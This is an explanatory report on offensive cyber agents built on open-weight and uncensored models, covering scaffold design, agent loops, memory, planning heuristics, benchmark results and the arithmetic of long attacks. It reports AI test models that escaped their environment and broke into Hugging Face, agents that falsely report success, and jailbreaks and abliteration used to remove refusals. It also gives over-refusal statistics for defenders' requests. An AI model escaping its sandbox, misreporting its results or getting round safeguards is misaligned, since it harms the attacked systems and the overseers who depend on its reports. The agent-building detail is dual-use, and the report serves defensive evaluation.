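# Offensive Cyber Agents Built on Uncensored Open-Weight Models

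## What are open-weight cyber agents, and why do people build them?

An offensive cyber agent is a language model inside software that lets it act on a computer system. The agent runs a tool, reads the output, keeps notes, changes its plan and tries again, until it breaks in or exhausts its budget. Some agents use a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 or Anthropic's Claude, which stays on machines the developer controls and is available to users only through an interface. Others use an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that represent what a model knows. Open source is a separate label for software with public source code, and some models are both open-weight and open source.

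The software around the model is the scaffold, often called a harness. It supplies tools, memory, planning and rules for when to stop.

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what a system's owner never intended, and an exploit is the code or technique that takes advantage of it. In penetration testing, a specialist attacks a system with the owner's permission to find such flaws before a criminal does. The standard exercise is a capture-the-flag task (CTF), in which a human or machine player recovers a hidden string from a deliberately weak system. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent must chain many steps into a complete attack. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes a range that imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The full attack takes 32 steps,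 and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Nobody defends the network while the agent works, so it is easier to attack than a well-guarded real one.

Models read and write text in tokens, fragments about the size of a short word. A token budget caps how many an agent may use. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at its shorter tasks and 100 million for each run on the range. Because tokens cost money, the cap limits spending as well as how long an agent can keep trying.

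### Three meanings of "uncensored"

People call a model "uncensored" when its weights are public, when it complies with harmful requests, or when it runs where nobody monitors it. These properties often occur together, but they are separate, and different people control them.

Developers decide whether to make a model's weights public. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai was giving GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By mid-September the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was describing GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model. Models with public weights can still refuse requests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's shorter tasks, mainly those in reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without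 its source code.

However, such refusals are weak. AISI bypassed DeepSeek's with little trouble. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests but failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, so the comparison with Claude needs outside confirmation. AISI separately supports the general point, noting that anyone who holds a model's weights can often reverse its refusal training with little effort, and that a developer cannot recall copies once they are released.

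A model can comply with requests while its weights stay private. Developers usually protect a closed model in two ways, by training it to refuse some requests and by running filters around it. OpenAI offers approved defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters, but reports that the model still refuses some legitimate work, such as penetration tests of production systems. The company therefore trained another model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less. In testing, it answered 95% of requests for advanced security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Only approved users can access it, and only through OpenAI.

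A developer can monitor a closed model for misuse and ban the accounts responsible, but can do neither when a stranger runs a copy of an open model's weights on a private machine. Closed models can also go unmonitored. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a popular platform for sharing AI models. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI recognised its models' role only after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July. This case shows that a model can go unmonitored even when its weights aren't public. It doesn't show the same for a model with its usual safeguards, because OpenAI had intentionally reduced them for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by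 one of its models* (2026).

"Uncensored" is most useful in its narrow sense, which is a model that does not refuse harmful requests, either because somebody altered it or because its developer never trained it to refuse. When someone runs such a model on private hardware, the developer cannot filter requests, close the user's account or withdraw the model.

### Lawful reasons to run one

The most obvious reason to build agents on open-weight models is confidentiality. A penetration tester handles a client's passwords, network maps and unfixed security flaws, and a contract may forbid sending any of that to an outside company. An open-weight model can run entirely on the tester's own machines, without sending data to the model's developer. AISI adds that no provider can change or retire the model, which matters to anyone who must repeat a test a year later.

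Cost is another reason to build on open-weight models. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI calculated that a 100-million-token run on its range would cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures don't account for whether the agent succeeds, so the institute also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. In the other pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. That gap is close to the "roughly half" that Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported for GLM-5.2 when it came out in June.

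Small models widen the cost difference. At the Black Hat conference in 2026, NVIDIA researchers Bar Lanyado and Eliya Cohen presented a tool that attacks companies' AI agents to find their weaknesses. SC Media (2026) reports their claim that a run with a small open model they had trained for the task cost 75 to 125 times less than a run with a leading closed model. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells the chips on which people host such models. The figure also covers only one specialised task, so it does not carry over to hacking in general. The researchers listed data privacy and fewer refusals among the other advantages.

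The third and most contentious reason is that closed models refuse some security requests. A request to write an exploit looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or from a security tester hired by the system's owner. Developers of closed models have responded by vetting users. Under its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme, OpenAI checks who a defender is and then blocks fewer of their requests. This helps defenders who have already been approved, but does little for a company that discovers an intrusion and has never applied.

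### The Hugging Face investigation

Hugging Face was in roughly that position in July 2026. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruding agent had left a log of more than 17,000 events, produced by a swarm of short-lived processes over a weekend. The investigators needed to reconstruct the sequence, find out which credentials the agent had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They planned to have language models read the log, and started with leading closed models.

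The providers' safeguards blocked the work because analysing an attack means submitting real attack commands and malicious code in bulk, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face did not at first say whose models these were. In a later report, which Forlini describes, it identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said that they "refused a large part of that work".

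The team switched to GLM-5.2, then about a month old, and ran it on the company's own infrastructure. According to SC Media, this was a compressed version from NVIDIA. Hugging Face says that the analysis took hours where such work usually takes days, and that none of the attacker's data, or the credentials in it, left its systems. It advised other defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and checking a capable model they can host themselves. The SANS Internet Storm Center diary entry *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* repeated the advice.

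The episode mainly supports public weights and private hosting. It is weaker evidence for uncensored models, although it is sometimes cited as a case for them. In its disclosure, Hugging Face names Z.ai's ordinary release and does not mention removing any refusals. The obstacle it describes was the providers' guardrails, and a provider's filters do not apply when someone else runs the weights on their own hardware. Hugging Face also had the staff and computing power to put a large model to work at short notice, which many victims of an intrusion would not have. The company wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

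On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own model evaluation had caused the Hugging Face intrusion. The attacking models were closed, and OpenAI had loosened their restrictions. In its disclosure, Hugging Face had complained that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy" and wrongly guessed that the agents ran on either a jailbroken closed model or an unrestricted open-weight one.

ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that Thomas Wolf, a founder of Hugging Face, retold the story of how the company used an open model to fend off an AI attack at the Slush conference in Helsinki. He concluded that the qualities that make open models useful to defenders can also help attackers. People who accept this still disagree about its implications. CBS News describes a July letter in which more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA,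 urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Saxe is more alarmed. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he argues that GLM-5.2 removed the friction that had kept attackers from long-running agentic work, and he expects a black market in hosted models and scaffolds. But he also objects to keeping the strongest closed models from defenders.

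### How common altered models are

Publishers on Hugging Face often label their own uploads, which allows a rough count of uncensored models. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July the platform hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", a term for models whose refusals have been removed. ThreatDown, a security vendor, counted more than 6,000. It also reported that people downloaded these models 22 million times in 30 days, and that the number of new ones rose from 75 in July 2025 to a peak of 822 in April 2026. CBS News found more than 8,000 search results for "abliterated" alone.

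*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), an academic study of uncensored models in cybercrime, identified 11,598 such models by August 2025. The researchers checked a random sample of 84, and all were uncensored. Later counts are smaller, but they are based on particular tags or search words. Because the total depends on the definition used, the smaller counts don't show that the number of models has fallen.

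All of these numbers are small compared with the whole platform. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) reports that a security specialist scanned 3.27 million public repositories for malware hidden in model files. Stokel-Walker's 6,500 is about one in 500 of that total. The ratio is approximate because the two figures date from different months.

An attacker needs only one good altered copy, so the share matters less than it might seem. Peter Garraghan, who founded the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. If he is even nearly right, the capability available to an attacker depends on the best open-weight model, not on how many altered copies exist. Download counts are also an uncertain guide to use, because an automated system can fetch the same file many times and a single download can serve many users.

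A model's tag is also little guide to its purpose. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but a model without refusals need not be designed for any of these. In early October the platform took down one altered model that its publisher had marketed for offensive cyber work. It left up others with similar marketing, and did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it treated them differently. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing refusals, told him that the process only "turns a model into an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove refusals themselves, but saw a real difference between that and mass distribution to anyone who asks.

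A model tagged as uncensored may still refuse some requests. In one publisher's own tests, the altered model refused 7.5% of harmful requests. More important for judging the danger, a model that answers every question may still be a poor hacker, and a model whose written answers look unremarkable may do much better once it can run a command, see the error and try something else. Many safety tests would miss that improvement because they only put questions to the model and score the text it returns. Cohen's advice at Black Hat was to "test agents like systems". The advice concerned companies' own AI agents, but it applies to hostile ones as well. Whether it is worth the considerable expense depends on how much the scaffold adds to the model and what a test without one misses.

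## How does a scaffold turn a language model into an acting agent?

A language model only produces text. If someone asks it how to test a web server, it can suggest a sensible first step, but it cannot take that step or find out whether it worked. The scaffold runs the action that the model's text describes, puts the result into the model's next input, and repeats the cycle.

### The agent loop

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, write the cycle as a short algorithm. Their agent has three parts: a language model, a memory and a scaffold. In practice the scaffold usually manages the memory too, but listing it separately makes it easier to see when it fills and when it empties. One round goes like this:

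1. The scaffold gives the model the task and the current contents of memory.
2. The model writes an action, such as a request to run a tool.
3. The scaffold carries out the action and collects the target's response.
4. A check returns 1 if the agent has solved the task and 0 if it hasn't.
5. The scaffold adds the action and the response to memory.

In the inner loop, the agent repeats these rounds until it solves the task or reaches a limit of N rounds. An outer loop allows up to k attempts, each starting with an empty memory. By default, Wei and colleagues allowed 20 rounds per attempt and ran each task 12 times, so an agent could take at most 240 actions on one task.

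A larger N gives the agent more rounds to react to what it finds, but some agents get stuck repeating one command, and extra rounds help them little. A larger k gives the agent more fresh starts, each of which can take a different route because a model's output varies from run to run. Raising either number improves results, with diminishing returns.

An attacker can start fresh only if the target can be reset or the attacker has several copies of it. Someone studying a program on their own computer can start again as often as they like. But a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords keeps the effects of earlier failures. Wei and colleagues call such targets stateful and set k to 1 for them.

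This affects how to read test scores. Researchers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an agent solves a task in 3 of 12 runs, its pass@1 is 25%, but its pass@4 is about 75%, because most sets of four runs include at least one success. Against a stateful target, 25% is the more relevant figure.

### One attempt, round by round

In an invented example, an isolated practice machine runs a website and a file-sharing service, and the hidden string is in a private folder. At the start, memory holds only the goal.

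| Round | What the agent does | What happens | What memory holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks for services on the machine | Finds the website and the file service | The goal; two services, neither examined |
| 2 | Guesses that the file service admits visitors without an account, and tries to enter | The service refuses | All of the above; visitor access failed, so the agent needs an account |
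| 3 | Drops that idea and searches the website for signs of an account | Finds an old page that lists a test account | All of the above; the account's details, marked as untried |
| 4 | Tries the test account on the file service | Opens the private folder and finds a string | All of the above; the account works; a string to submit for checking |

The refusal in round 2 improves the plan only because the agent stores it in memory. Without that entry, the agent might try visitor access again. If N were 3, the attempt would end with an untried account in memory, and the agent would have to find the account again on the next attempt.

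### PentestGPT and the human relay

The earliest systems could not complete this loop alone. *PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) first tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard on 13 practice machines with people acting for the models. The models suggested each step, and certified penetration testers carried it out without adding their own judgement, then typed the results back in. To credit partial progress, the researchers divided the machines into 182 sub-tasks. GPT-4 completed 95 sub-tasks and solved five machines, while Bard solved two machines and GPT-3.5 solved one.

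The most common cause of failure was that the models lost track of earlier results (74 cases), followed by invalid commands (55). The models also focused on whatever had come up most recently, so they pursued one service at length and neglected the others.

PentestGPT addressed these problems by running a model in three separate sessions. A reasoning session maintained a "task tree", an outline of everything done, failed or still to do, and chose the next task. A generation session received only that task and turned it into exact instructions, which a person still carried out. A parsing session shortened long tool outputs before they reached the other sessions.

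With GPT-4, this design solved eight of the 13 machines, but none of the hard ones, and completed 58.6% more sub-tasks than GPT-4 alone. Without its reasoning session, the system completed only 53.6% as many sub-tasks as the full version, fewer than GPT-4 completed with no scaffold. A poorly matched scaffold can therefore make a model perform worse. On ten machines from a live hacking platform, PentestGPT solved about half at a total cost of $131.50, although the paper's counts range from four to six. A machine counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded.

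A model and a human operator produced these scores together. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) points out that in one demonstration the operator worked out without the agent's help that a firewall was blocking a tool. The demonstration wasn't part of the benchmark, so it doesn't overturn the comparison with plain GPT-4, but it leaves the human contribution uncertain.

Refusals were a smaller obstacle. OpenAI's models avoided producing some hacking content, so the researchers used jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. An uncensored model would have made the jailbreaks unnecessary, but it would not have fixed the lost results or the invalid commands.

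### Tool calls

*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's development through 81 papers and identifies the human relay as the first bottleneck that developers removed. They replaced it with tool calls, in which the model names a tool and fills in its settings in a fixed format, and the scaffold runs the tool and returns the output. PentestGPT's default mode now also runs without a person, through a general coding agent, according to Help Net Security's *PentestGPT* (2026). The three-session design remains as an optional interactive mode, which also works with models on the user's own machine.

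*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest classification of these designs. It compares scaffolds by the number and roles of their agents, their planning, memory, tool use and outside knowledge, and the benchmarks that test them. It divides tools into general ones, such as a command line or a place to run code; security tools, such as scanners; and specialised tools that need a continuous session or a graphical interface.

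Tool calls let a model act, but they also let its mistakes take effect. A model may choose the wrong tool, fill in a setting incorrectly or misread the output. It may also damage the machine it runs on, so Peng and colleagues recommend isolating it. Some scaffolds check the settings before a tool runs and convert the output into a standard form.

Adding more tools does not reliably help. When Peng and colleagues removed tools from one scaffold, CyberStrikeAI, its score hardly changed, partly because the agent wrote its own code to replace them. Many scaffolds also search a library of known flaws and techniques and add the closest match to the model's input. This is meant to fill gaps in what the model learned in training, but it can lower performance. Three of the six scaffolds that the researchers tested with and without the library scored clearly higher without it, mainly because the retrieved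 text often did not fit the target and sent the agent after the wrong flaw.

### Memory

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Even within that limit, models often overlook information in the middle of a long input. This matters in hacking because a password found early may not be useful until dozens of steps later.

Scaffolds compress the history they keep. Some summarise each tool's output as it arrives. Others wait until the history passes a threshold, then have the model condense the older parts. The crudest method is to cut text without summarising it. AutoPentest, for example, keeps only the first and last 3,000 characters of any command output longer than 30,000, which discards at least four-fifths of it.

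Where the scaffold stores the information matters too. Peng and colleagues distinguish three arrangements:

- **In the context:** notes stay in the model's input, where it sees them every round. This is simple, but the notes compete for space with everything else.
- **In an external store:** the scaffold saves findings in a file or database and retrieves them when they seem relevant. This saves space, but a poor search can miss the entry that matters.
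- **In the plan:** each task in a tree or graph carries its own history, so the agent can see what it tried on a particular path.

Compression shortens an overfull context by discarding information, often before it is clear which details will matter. In the invented case above, a summary of round 3 that read "website contains old pages" would be accurate but would leave out the test account. Peng and colleagues cite an experiment with the scaffold EnIGMA in which an overly simple summariser lowered the success rate by 2.6%. Summaries can also introduce lasting errors. If one wrongly records that a path failed, the agent may never return to it.

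### Planning

Without a plan, a model tends to pursue its latest idea. The simplest plan is linear. The agent either follows fixed stages, from gathering information to breaking in, or chooses each step based on the result of the last. A linear plan keeps the agent progressing, but it handles setbacks badly. An attacker who gains new access often needs to gather information again, which a fixed sequence of stages doesn't allow.

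A tree keeps several possible routes open. When one fails, the agent can return to the point where the routes split and take another, which is what PentestGPT's task tree was for. But branches don't easily share information, so a password the agent finds on one branch may not reach another branch that needs it. Large trees also take more work to maintain.

A graph can connect any item to any other, so a single discovery can support several lines of attack. VulnBot, for example, uses one to record which tasks depend on which. But if the model adds a false finding, the error can distort later plans through its connections. PTFusion reports that its agent could still get stuck repeating the same check after a tool failed.

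### Deciding when to give up

None of these structures gives an agent a way to judge whether a route is worth pursuing. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* that this is the main weakness of existing designs. They ran five open-source agents, including the original PentestGPT, and examined 200 failed runs. In 42% of these runs, the agent lacked a necessary tool or knowledge, or used a tool incorrectly. In the other 58%, it had what it needed but lost information, committed too early to one route, explored without ever acting, or failed to connect its steps.

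How much the tools mattered depended on the length of the task. Missing or misused tools explained 68% of failures on web tasks that took one to three steps. On a simulated corporate network of five machines, where an attack needs five to ten connected steps, 79% of failures persisted after the tools improved.

The researchers also found that the choice of scaffold made less difference with better models. The five agents completed between 27% and 39% of 104 web tasks with GPT-4o, and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5. The researchers conclude that much of the older scaffolding compensated for weaknesses that newer models no longer have. All the models they tested were closed, so the results do not show how much an open-weight model would still benefit from that scaffolding.

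Their new design, PentestGPT v2, estimates the difficulty of each route from four quantities, each between 0 and 1:

difficulty = 0.3 × remaining distance + 0.3 × (1 − evidence) + 0.2 × context load + 0.2 × (1 − past success)

Remaining distance is the model's estimate of how many steps a route has left, compared with other routes. Evidence is higher for a confirmed finding than for a guess. Context load is the share of the context window already in use, and past success is the share of actions on the route that worked. When a route's score is above 0.6, the agent gathers more information. When it is below 0.3, the agent tries to break in. Between those values, the model decides. If the score stays above 0.8 after three attempts, the agent abandons the route.

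Suppose a route scores 0.8 for distance and only 0.3 for evidence because it rests on a guess. The agent has used 0.4 of its context, and its success rate is 0.2. The difficulty is 0.69, so the agent investigates further. If it then finds a working password, the distance might fall to 0.1, while the evidence might rise to 0.8 and the success rate to 0.5. The difficulty would then drop to 0.27, and the agent would attack.

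To see what each part contributed, the researchers added them one at a time to GPT-5.2:

| Configuration | Web tasks completed | Practice machines solved (of 13) | Network machines compromised (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line only | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| Tool layer added | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| Difficulty-guided search added | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| Separate memory added | 85% | 12 | 4 |

Better tools helped most on the short web tasks and made no difference on the network, which fits the diagnosis. But the order in which the parts were added may affect how much each seems to help, because the memory was tested only with the new search already in place.

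With Claude Opus 4.5, PentestGPT v2 reached 91% on the web tasks, while no older system exceeded 61% with any model. The team was testing its own design and left its competitors at their default settings, so the true gap may be smaller. The 13 practice machines also have published solutions, which the models may have seen in training. The system solved 10 of 13 newly released machines in a live competition in 2025, which is better evidence.

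The original PentestGPT took an average of 12.4 steps before changing direction, compared with 5.1 for PentestGPT v2. On one machine, the original stalled after 47 failed attempts at the same approach, while v2 changed course and gained full control. But v2 can also abandon a route too early. On a machine with an undocumented protocol, it dropped the relevant route after three failures because its difficulty score cannot distinguish an impossible route from an unfamiliar one.

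### Dividing the work

Several agents can share a task so that no single context window has to hold everything. Peng and colleagues count a component as a separate agent if it has its own role, its own context window and the authority to make decisions. Typically, a planner chooses the tasks, an executor runs the tools and a summariser condenses the results.

BlacksmithAI, an open-source scaffold, divides the work further. Help Net Security's *BlacksmithAI* describes a coordinating agent that assigns tasks to five specialist agents, which gather information, list the target's services, analyse weaknesses, attempt exploits and examine what an attacker could do after breaking in. The model behind them can run on an organisation's own infrastructure. Yohannes Gebrekirstos, who created BlacksmithAI, says he based the scaffold on human penetration-testing teams, which divide the work to be more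 thorough. The analogy is reasonable, but he offers no test results to support it. Unlike human specialists, who bring different knowledge to a team, several agents may all run on the same model.

Agents can lose information each time they hand over work, because a specialist receives only what the coordinator passes on and returns only a summary. When agents work in a fixed order, an early error carries through to the end. A coordinator that chooses the order can misdirect the whole team with its own mistakes. Dividing the work therefore doesn't guarantee better results. Peng and colleagues found that three single-agent designs ranked among the top six of 13 scaffolds on easy and medium tasks.

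Most scaffolds assign roles through written instructions, which a model may stop following as its context fills up. Developers can instead train a model for its role. Peng and colleagues report that trained roles are more stable, but training requires carefully prepared data and must be repeated if the role changes. Heavy training can also make the model worse at general tasks.

### Checking claimed success

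Models sometimes report success when they have failed. Eight of the 13 scaffolds that Peng and colleagues tested reported the wrong text as the hidden string at least once. Some mistook encoded text for the hidden string. Switching to Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 did not stop the false reports.

This seems to conflict with Wei and colleagues' view that hacking tasks have perfect verifiers, since a submitted string is either right or wrong. But their loop stops early only when an outside check confirms the answer. A scaffold that accepts the model's answer without that check can end the attempt while there are still rounds left to find the real string.

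Even a reliable check at the end doesn't show which earlier step went wrong, so some scaffolds also check intermediate steps. The original PentestGPT tested whether an update to its task tree had changed only the lowest-level entries. This caught accidental damage to the tree but would miss a false entry at the lowest level. BreachSeek uses a separate agent to evaluate results, which adds another model call and another judgement that may be wrong.

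Real systems contain no hidden string to submit, but Wei and colleagues argue that success is usually still obvious because the attacker gains access or obtains restricted data. A defender can exploit that with decoys, such as a fake service that appears vulnerable. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that PentestGPT v2 cannot tell a convincing decoy from a real weakness, so its evidence score could rise as it pursues the decoy.

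## Why can a chat-based test understate what the model can do?

A chat-based test scores a model's text answers without letting it act on a system and see the result. Such tests are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but they leave out most of what a scaffold supplies. How much this matters depends on what the test measures and why the model failed.

### Three kinds of chat-based test

Multiple-choice tests measure a model's knowledge of subjects such as encryption or network protocols. A high score shows that the model can recognise correct answers, but a low score is harder to interpret because an agent with a command line can often look up a fact it doesn't know, or try two possibilities and see which one works.

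Single-turn code tests measure how often a model's first draft works, because the model writes one response and the tester runs it. Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (2024) includes tests of this kind. According to Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Project Zero, a security research team at Google, the model in these tests received a program's full source code and had to reply with a single input that would crash the program. It was not allowed to write out any reasoning.

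Refusal tests measure a model's willingness to help with harmful requests, by counting how many it declines or grading how harmful its answers are. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, points out that such tests examine only the released version, while an attacker can retrain an open-weight model. Refusals are also a poor guide to skill, because they vary with the subject, and a model that won't help to secure a server may still be able to do it. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports that models declined 43.8% of defenders' requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs.

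### What a single answer leaves out

**Feedback.** *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) tested the same models on the same tasks with either a single answer or up to ten turns, in which the model saw what happened each time its code ran. The tasks were ordinary database queries and shell commands, not hacking.

| Model | Database, one answer | Database, ten turns | Shell, one answer | Shell, ten turns |
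|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.1% | 73.7% | 34.0% | 48.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.5% | 47.3% | 34.5% | 46.5% |
| Vicuna-13B (open-weight) | 2.6% | 6.3% | 16.0% | 24.5% |
| StarChat-16B (open-weight) | 8.9% | 9.7% | 17.7% | 23.7% |

When limited to one answer per database task, GPT-4 and StarChat looked equally poor. With feedback over up to ten turns, GPT-4 solved more than seven times as many tasks as StarChat. Part of GPT-4's gain came from inspecting the database before committing to an answer. The ten-turn test also stopped as soon as a checker confirmed success, and a real target wouldn't provide that confirmation.

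The two open-weight models gained much less, but they were small even for 2023, so their results are weak evidence about a model such as GLM-5.2. A recent comparison of one open-weight model in both conditions is hard to find. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) observe in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* that researchers now more often evaluate new models as agents.

A chat-based test can understate a model's ability because the model has no tools. Some security problems need exact calculation, such as converting a number to 32-bit binary. A model may know which number to convert and still get a digit wrong, but with a Python interpreter it can run code to do the conversion. With a debugger, it can look at a program's memory while the program runs instead of guessing from the source code.

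A model's first attempt isn't always its best. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) cites a Google DeepMind finding that agents often know the correct action but do not rank it first. A test that allows no retries scores this as a failure.

**Stored state.** Each question in a chat-based test usually stands alone, so the test cannot show whether a model would keep track of its earlier findings. An agent test can also understate this ability if it limits how much of its history the model sees. The first agent that Turtayev and colleagues ran saw only its last five actions, with each result cut to 500 characters. They later gave it the full history but didn't measure the effect of that change separately.

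**Token budget.** A model that must answer at once can't work through the problem first. Agents also need enough steps to finish a task. When Glazunov and Brand doubled the limit from 16 steps to 32, the share of one set of tasks that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro solved rose from about 60% to 76%. AISI allows far more tokens on its cyber range than any single answer could use.

If a test scores both refusals and wrong answers as zero, a refusal can be mistaken for inability. This matters for an open-weight model because removing refusals is easier than adding a missing skill.

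### The arithmetic of a long attack

Errors accumulate over a long task. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, like the one on AISI's simulated corporate network, and the agent completes each step with probability p. If any failure ends the attack, the chance of finishing is p³², which is 19% when p is 95%.

If the agent can retry each failed step once, a step fails only if both attempts fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)². When p is 95%, this is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole chain succeeds 92% of the time.

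| Reliability per step | 32 steps, no retries | 32 steps, one retry per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% |

A model that succeeds 90% of the time and can retry does as well as one that succeeds 99% of the time but can't retry. A chat-based test might roughly measure the success rate without retries, but it doesn't measure whether the model can recover from an error.

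The 92% figure assumes that failures are independent, so a second attempt is as likely to work as the first, that the agent can detect them, and that they are reversible, so the target is still there to attack. Any of these assumptions can be wrong in practice.

A model that has made a mistake may well repeat it. In *Language Agents as Hackers*, Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues tested GPT-4 on CTF tasks in 2023. It tended to repeat failed commands with small adjustments, and it solved nothing after its fourth turn. *Watching Agents Work*, Koyalwar's 2026 account of agents attacking practice websites, describes an agent that read the correct address from a file and then sent 24 requests in a row to the wrong one. If a second attempt works only half the time, the chance of completing the 32 steps drops from 92% to 44%.

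Agents also don't reliably notice their own failures. Some, for example, submitted the wrong text as a hidden string. If the agent notices only half of its failures, and an unnoticed failure ruins the attack, the attack has a 43% chance of succeeding.

Reversibility depends on the target. UK AISI and CAISI (2026), the British and American government bodies that test AI models, note that the simulated network imposes no penalty for setting off alerts, so an agent there can trigger them and keep trying. On a stateful target, a failure can end the attack. If one failure in five does so, the chance of success is 68%. With all three problems at once, it is 27%, not much better than with no retries.

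An attacker who can restart the whole attack is more likely to succeed, since ten independent attempts with a 19% chance each give an 88% chance of at least one success. Wallace and colleagues think that a well-resourced attacker working in private could make many attempts, for example when searching public source code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

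The steps of a real attack vary in difficulty, so these percentages are not forecasts. They do show how much success on a long task depends on recovering from errors.

### Project Naptime

*CYBERSECEVAL 2* found that no model did very well at exploiting software flaws and concluded that language models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence in their current state. Two months later, Glazunov and Brand reran two groups of its tests with a scaffold called Naptime, which gave the model a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and an automatic check of whether its solution worked. They also had the model make repeated fresh attempts instead of considering every hypothesis in one run.

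Buffer overflow tests require the model to make a program write past the end of a block of memory. In the memory corruption tests, it must crash the program. GPT-4 Turbo's scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Test | One answer | 20 answers | Naptime, one attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
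| Memory corruption, corrected | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

Google's headline result was that scores rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on buffer overflows and from 0.24 to 0.76 on memory corruption. The buffer overflow gain is well supported. GPT-4 Turbo's published score was 0.05, and allowing it 20 plain answers raised that only to 0.20. That increase came entirely from partial solutions, which Glazunov and Brand expected to level off around 0.50. Naptime reached 0.71 in a single attempt, so most of the gain came from interaction and tools.

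The second pair of scores is harder to compare because the 0.24 was the previous best by any model, while GPT-4 Turbo's own score was 0.16. Glazunov and Brand had also added a tool that detects crashes more reliably, which doubled GPT-4 Turbo's single-answer score to 0.32 without an agent. They then discovered that some of the programs had an unintended, much easier solution. In the corrected version, with 20 attempts allowed both with and without the scaffold, the scaffold raised the score from 0.32 to 0.55. That is still a large gain, but about a quarter of the 0.76 had depended on the easy solution.

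Weaker models benefited less from Naptime. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 on buffer overflows with 20 plain answers and 0.21 with 20 Naptime attempts. Glazunov and Brand explain that smaller models struggle to chain several tool calls together without a mistake. But part of the problem was that the instructions never told the model it had to exploit a flaw. When they added this, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to 0.72. All four models they tested were closed, so the experiment did not directly measure open-weight models.

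### InterCode-CTF from 2023 to 2024

InterCode-CTF consists of 100 tasks from a hacking competition for high-school students. Agents could run commands from the beginning, so it was never a chat-based test. Its history shows that even an interactive test can badly understate a model's ability when the scaffold is poor.

In the original 2023 paper, GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 tasks within ten turns. The open-weight Vicuna-13B and StarChat-16B got no score because they could not consistently write commands the scaffold could parse. In 2024, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 tasks, and the EnIGMA scaffold reached 72 of 100. That December, Turtayev and colleagues at the research group Palisade solved 81 of 85, or 95%, with a fairly simple agent.

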